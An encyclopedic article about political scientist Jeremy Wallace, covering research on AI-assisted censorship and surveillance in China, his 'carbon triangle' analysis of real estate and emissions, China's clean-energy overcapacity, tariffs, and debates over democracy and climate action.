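This carefully designed study is the best evidence against the essay's more sweeping claims, but it concerns control of citizens, while the essay is mainly about what rulers know. Wallace argued in his dissertation that protests help Beijing learn about abuses by local officials. If cameras deter protest in a prefecture, its officials may be behaving just as badly, and Beijing may be less likely to hear of it. *AI-tocracy* leaves open whether that happens.

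### Censors short of examples

The best support for the essay comes from Eddie Yang, a political scientist now at Purdue. According to Farrell, Yang independently developed a very similar argument and then tested it.

Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, had already shown how censorship affects software. They trained word embeddings on two Chinese-language encyclopedias: Baidu Baike, which is subject to Chinese censorship, and Chinese Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The two sets of embeddings linked concepts such as democracy and collective action with very different adjectives. Programs that use the embeddings can inherit these differences.

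Yang then asked how this affects censorship. A program learns to recognize forbidden posts from examples, but frightened people write few of them, so the program has little to learn from. Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo with a political-sensitivity model that a Chinese social media company had used. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that the censoring software becomes less accurate as repression increases. The loss is greatest in political crises, when people say things they had kept to themselves and the software was not trained on anything like them. Purdue University announced in 2025 that the *American Journal of Political Science* had accepted the paper.

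Giving the program more Chinese posts barely helped, because they had the same gaps. Posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter helped a good deal. However, in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026) argues that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on foreign platforms, and that imported data cannot fill the gaps. The two accounts could both be right if foreign posts improve the program without fully fixing it. Law has no data of his own, but he notes that Chinese platforms still employ human censors to judge ambiguous cases.

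The protests of November 2022 fit Yang's account. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for a filter to detect. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* describes how the movement against lockdowns had grown for months despite heavy censorship and surveillance. One episode cannot show that censorship failed to prevent the protests because of poor training data, since furious people might have protested under any filter.

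Yang's findings and those in *AI-tocracy* may both be right, because the two kinds of software do different jobs. Facial recognition matches a face to a picture, and fear doesn't make a citizen's face harder to match, but a censorship program has to work out what people mean, which they are trying to hide. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. They accept that AI is good at identifying someone the state already suspects but think it is far less reliable at picking out unknown opponents from a whole population.

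Part of their case is arithmetic. Suppose that ten people in a population of one million are real threats and that a program classifies 99 percent of people correctly. It will probably catch all ten or nearly all, but also flag 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged is a threat. The police can pursue everyone flagged and create new enemies, or raise the threshold for flagging people and miss some of the ten.

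Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can change this. That claim is too strong, because a program with 99.999 percent accuracy would flag only about ten innocent people. The main difficulty is reaching that accuracy when the people in question are rare and hiding, and the shortage of examples that Yang describes matters more there than the arithmetic.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace also apply the argument to the local officials Wallace studies. Local governments may suppress a system's alerts if Beijing demands stability, or inflate them if it demands vigilance. Officials can also falsify digital systems for their own ends. During the pandemic, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code that decided where they could go. In 2022, when rural banks in Henan province were in trouble, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them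 from traveling to protest.

### What rulers could learn

None of these studies measured whether China's leaders now understand their country better or worse than before. Yang came closest, but tested only how well software censors posts, and leaders may have other sources of information.

Wallace was more cautious in his December 2022 interview with The China Project than in *Foreign Affairs*. He said that technology was pushing in both directions and that he did not know which effect was dominant. He cited satellite images, which computers can now use to watch crops grow or count containers in a port, making false figures riskier to report. Harvest claims like those of the Great Leap Forward would now be hard to keep up. But he also pointed to Xi's tighter control of the press and of what ordinary people post, which technology had made easier.

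His two examples match the two parts of the authoritarian information problem. Satellites help a ruler check what officials do, while censorship hides what citizens think. Roberts made a related point to Truex, that a government that uses machines for surveillance depends less on human agents, who have interests of their own. AI could therefore reduce the dishonest reporting from below that Wallace spent years studying, while making it harder to learn what citizens think. *Spirals of Delusion* treats the two problems together and predicts that both will get worse. The evidence since then supports the prediction about citizens better than the one about officials, although the Henan case shows that local governments can tamper with new systems too.

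Language models could help rulers in a similar way, by reading far more reports than any staff could. But Chinese rules require companies to censor their models. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes how Weibo has integrated DeepSeek's model, which answers searches on certain topics with the official narrative. Roberts found that DeepSeek refused some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. The government could run an uncensored version for itself, but that model would still have learned from Chinese text that had passed through censorship.

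In a 2023 post, Farrell drew on Yang's Twitter result to suggest that if censors do better with posts from uncensored platforms, authoritarian governments have a hidden dependence on freer countries for accurate information. He added that AI companies in free countries similarly depend on knowledge that people produce together, as in science, and may be damaging it. One reader objected that the Chinese party has ruled since 1949 without especially good information about public opinion, and may not need it now. Wallace's first book lends this objection some support, since it explains the party's survival largely by where people live and who receives subsidies. But bad information can be disastrous for the people even when the regime survives, as it was in the famine.

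Wallace's website lists no second essay on AI, and most of his later work is about energy and climate.

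## Johns Hopkins SAIS and the study of China's clean energy, since 2023

Wallace moved from Cornell to SAIS in July 2024 together with Jessica Chen Weiss. In its announcement, the school called them "internationally recognized China scholars" and said their arrival continued its reputation for policy-relevant China research. The move also made Wallace a colleague of Henry Farrell. As of August 2026, Wallace's website listed him as the holder of the Barnett chair, a non-resident senior fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, an editor at Good Authority and the author of the newsletter China Lab.

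Wallace's research had turned toward climate change before he left Cornell. China produces about 30 percent of the world's carbon emissions, and in 2020 Xi Jinping promised to make the country carbon neutral by 2060. As a Wilson China Fellow in 2023–24, Wallace studied how the way China finances growth hindered that goal.

### The carbon triangle

Wallace described the problem in *The Carbon Triangle*, a 2023 essay for Phenomenal World. The triangle's corners are land, finance and real estate, and his account begins with local governments' shortage of money. Only the central government can levy taxes, but a 1994 reform let cities convert land for urban use. Because a city controls the supply of building land, developers have to bid against one another for leases. Land sales provided about 30 percent of local revenue in 2021. Construction also raised GDP whether or not anyone used the buildings,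 which suited officials under the limited, quantified vision.

Developers found plenty of buyers because Chinese families had savings and few places to put them. Capital controls kept their money in the country, interest rates were low, and the stock market was erratic. Apartments looked safe because the government had repeatedly stepped in to support prices. Many families paid before their homes were built. Real estate grew to about a quarter of GDP, while some 30 million new apartments stood empty.

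All this building needs steel and cement. China makes about half of the world's supply of each, and the two industries there cause about 7 percent of global carbon dioxide emissions, as much as India. Most of the emissions from constructing a building come from its frame. If a bankrupt developer abandons a tower as a concrete shell, most of its construction emissions have therefore already occurred, even though the tower houses no one.

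In 2020 Beijing cut off new loans to developers that crossed three "red lines". These limited liabilities to 70 percent of assets, net debt to the value of equity, and short-term borrowing to cash on hand. Evergrande, one of the largest developers, defaulted with over $300 billion in debt. Local governments' income from land fell by nearly a third in 2022, and homebuyers in about a hundred cities joined mortgage boycotts.

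Wallace thought in 2023 that the slump could help the climate a lot. If residential construction fell to 600 million square meters a year, cement production could drop from well over 2 billion tons to 1.2 billion, and steel production might fall too. That would cut carbon dioxide emissions by a gigaton (a billion tons) a year, or 2 percent of global emissions.

He was less hopeful a year later, in *China's Carbon Triangle* (2024). Real estate's use of steel had halved, from 412 million tons in 2020 to roughly 200 million in 2023, but new factories were using much of the steel no longer going into apartments. Wallace now put the reduction in emissions closer to half a gigaton. That figure is twelve times the 40 million tons saved in March 2024, when steel and cement output was lower than a year earlier. One month is weak evidence for an annual estimate, and the figure covers only one year's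 decline, whereas the gigaton was the whole decline from the boom to a sustainable level of building. The first estimate may still prove right, since analysts expected cement production of about 1.85 billion tons in 2024, which left room for a much larger decline.

The Wilson Center described the project as a study of city-level data on local finances, debts, construction and emissions, but the essay Wallace published breaks the data down only by province. By his figures, Inner Mongolia emitted about eight times as much carbon per yuan of output as Guangdong in 2021. He does not test whether the places that relied most on selling land also emitted the most, which would be the most direct check on his theory.

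### Factories instead of apartments

Wallace had expected China to replace construction with household spending. Economists had recommended this for nearly two decades, usually through a stronger social safety net. But Xi distrusts welfare, and in 2021 he warned against a "trap" of "raising idlers". New bank lending went to industry instead, with most of the activity in solar panels, batteries and electric cars.

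In 2024 Wallace cautioned that these industries were still tiny compared with real estate. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* cites an analysis in which clean energy accounted for over 90 percent of China's investment growth and more than half of its GDP growth in 2025. Wallace told the German broadcaster DW that the median new car in China is now electric, while in the United States closer to 10 percent of new cars are.

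*Wired* published Wallace's account of the boom in January 2026 as "China's Renewable Energy Revolution Is a Huge Mess That Might Save the World". In a passage he reprinted in China Lab's *Hot, Cheap, and Out of Control*, he compares the world's electricity capacity in 2024, about 10 terawatts from all sources, with the 1 terawatt of solar panels that Chinese factories can now make every year. That rate is extraordinary, although ten years of panels would not replace all existing capacity, because a panel generates much less over a year than a coal plant of the same capacity. Wallace mainly argues that nobody planned the boom. He calls it "a runaway train of competition" and thinks that most writers make it sound far too orderly.

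He explained the overbuilding in "Capacity Returns", an April 2026 essay for The BREAK—DOWN, and in a companion post, China Lab's *Returns to Capacity* (2026). American investors seek the highest expected profit, so useful things that earn little stay unbuilt. Chinese investment depends much less on expected profit. State-controlled banks have long favored state-owned firms with mediocre returns, and capital controls keep savings from going abroad for higher returns. Money therefore keeps flowing into crowded industries until competition wipes out the profits. Weak firms would normally close then, but local governments keep many of them open for fear of losing them.

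Suppose a solar panel costs 100 yuan to make and sells for 90 to a buyer in, say, Pakistan or Brazil. Someone in China has to cover the other 10 yuan, whether the firm's shareholders, its lender or the local government that supports it. Chinese savers also pay if their bank gives them little interest so that it can lend at low rates.

Wallace argues that economists should also count "returns to capacity", the benefits of investment that never reach the investors. Workers get jobs, consumers get cheap products, and competition improves the technology. Spare factories also help in an emergency. When the 2026 war in the Gulf cut fossil fuel supplies and raised prices, demand rose for the equipment that China had overbuilt. He says he is not recommending Chinese policies to the United States.

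The idea is useful, but he has not quantified it, and it needs a limit. Building apartments that sat empty also created jobs and drew on the same undisciplined capital, but people use the solar panels. Whether Chinese investment is wasteful therefore depends on what gets built, and a system that gives little weight to profit needs another way to find out what people want.

The losses also reach beyond China. Coal towns lose their livelihoods, and owners of fossil fuel companies lose the value of their assets. Wallace explained in China Focus' *It's Not Always Sunny in Beijing* that in Pakistan, Chinese panels are displacing gas plants built with Chinese money. Households with panels buy less from the grid, so its fixed costs fall on fewer customers. Those customers' bills rise, which gives them a reason to buy panels too.

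### Tariffs

American manufacturers compete with Chinese firms that can sell at a loss for years. The Biden administration raised tariffs on Chinese clean technology, and Donald Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods again in 2025. That April, Wallace and his SAIS colleague Jonas Nahm argued in *Foreign Policy* that tariffs could not stop China's clean energy industry. Herbert Crowther of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, gave one reason in Semafor's *China can win an energy trade war with the US*: the United States "was never the driving force" behind the industry's growth. The Alliance for American Manufacturing wants more protection, but it gives another reason in *Shockwaves*, where it complains that Chinese companies send their goods to America through Vietnam and Mexico.

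The argument is weaker if Europe and the big developing countries follow the United States in closing their markets, because the industry already makes more than it can sell at a profit and would then be in real trouble.

Many supporters of trade barriers have goals other than stopping the industry. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, worried that Chinese electric cars could send sensitive data to Beijing, according to Cipher News' *Trade is key to countering China's clean energy dominance*. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2024) agrees with much of Wallace's case, warning that escalating tariffs would make clean technology more expensive and slow its spread. But it supports some trade measures because China could use its hold on supply chains to coerce other countries. That risk remains even if Nahm and Wallace are right about the industry's future. The risk is smaller for solar power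 than for imported gas, however, because installed panels keep working when deliveries stop.

### Whether dictatorships do better on climate

In *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (2025), Wallace and Nomi Claire Lazar, a professor at the University of Ottawa, argued that dictatorships are not better suited to climate action, a possibility some people have considered because of China's lead in clean energy. The essay was written for the *Journal of Democracy* and also appeared in Portuguese as *Crise climática* (2025).

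Lazar and Wallace answer two complaints about democracy, that it is too slow and that oil companies have captured it. They accept that fossil fuel companies turn money into political power, but add that ordinary people also have reasons to resist change, because the value of their homes, cars and pensions depends on the current energy system. Dictators face resistance too. In *Can democracy solve the climate crisis?* (2025), Wallace noted that China builds power lines more forcefully than the United States but does not find it much easier to put thousands of coal miners out of work.

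The essay also draws on his research into false statistics. When a ruler orders lower emissions, officials may lower only the reported figures. Chinese officials have switched off air monitors when pollution rose, and some have cut power to their own districts to bring emissions figures down.

Lazar and Wallace also oppose the use of emergency powers. By late 2024, 2,364 governments at various levels had declared climate emergencies, mostly as symbolic gestures. Legal emergency powers are for sudden, temporary dangers that leave no time to pass a law. Climate change is urgent but will last for generations, so legislatures have time to act. They add that the routine use of emergency powers by governments in Weimar Germany made it easier for Hitler to do away with constitutional safeguards.

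They argued mainly against Ross Mittiga, a political theorist at SOAS in London, who replied in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (2025). He gives the example of scientists finding an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth by the end of the century, where only decades of work starting now can prevent a catastrophe. Mittiga would call that an emergency, although it is neither sudden nor brief. The example works against their definition, but it does less to answer their fear of what a government might do with special powers held for decades.

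Mittiga also denied that he favors dictatorship. He had written that a fully authoritarian regime like China's could not become legitimate through its climate policy alone, and he wants citizens' assemblies with legal authority. He accused Lazar and Wallace of offering a false choice between China and the Western status quo, and said there is no good evidence that either kind of regime does better on climate.

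The evidence supports Mittiga's argument more than Lazar and Wallace's. They relied on four publications cited in a footnote to Mittiga's earlier article, which they said showed that democracies do more on climate change, especially those with little corruption. One of the four is an exchange of book reviews and another is a magazine article. In *Confronting Our Common Enemy*, Hafner-Burton, Mildenberger and colleagues (2025) agree that authoritarianism is not the answer, but do not think regime type is the main constraint, because carbon interests can capture either kind of government.

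In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), Lazar and Wallace denied that eco-authoritarianism is a straw man. They also said they did not endorse present institutions and that the ability to change institutions is one of democracy's main strengths. This position is closer to Mittiga's than the first essay suggested.

Wallace's later writing on solar power partly supports their case. If unplanned competition drove the boom, the boom is poor evidence for rule by decree. But state-controlled banks and capital controls helped pay for it, and democracies would find those hard to copy. Thea Riofrancos, another contributor to the forum, made the related point that planning may be difficult to reconcile with electoral cycles.

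### Seeing China from outside

Wallace has also studied how much Chinese citizens talk about the climate. In *What's not trending on Weibo*, Liu and Wallace (2023) examined more than 348,000 trending topics on the social media platform from June 2017 to February 2021. Only 336, about one in a thousand, concerned climate change, and even then the posts rarely discussed it in depth. The low number is hard to interpret because people may be uninterested or may avoid the subject, and the platform and its censors also influence what trends.

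Outside researchers have the same trouble with many other subjects. In *How Do We Know What's Happening in China?* (2024), an essay for *Foreign Policy*, Wallace recalled that archives and government data had slowly become more available after the early 1980s. Access then declined under Xi, and declined faster during the pandemic. He thinks careful work is still possible for people who know where to look.

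When Wallace wrote about the carbon triangle, China had not released official emissions statistics for years, so he used independent estimates for each province. But those estimates are based on official provincial energy statistics, and any false reports in the statistics would carry over.

On his website, Wallace describes his next book, about China and the green tech revolution, as his principal research. As of August 2026, he had not announced a title or publication date there.
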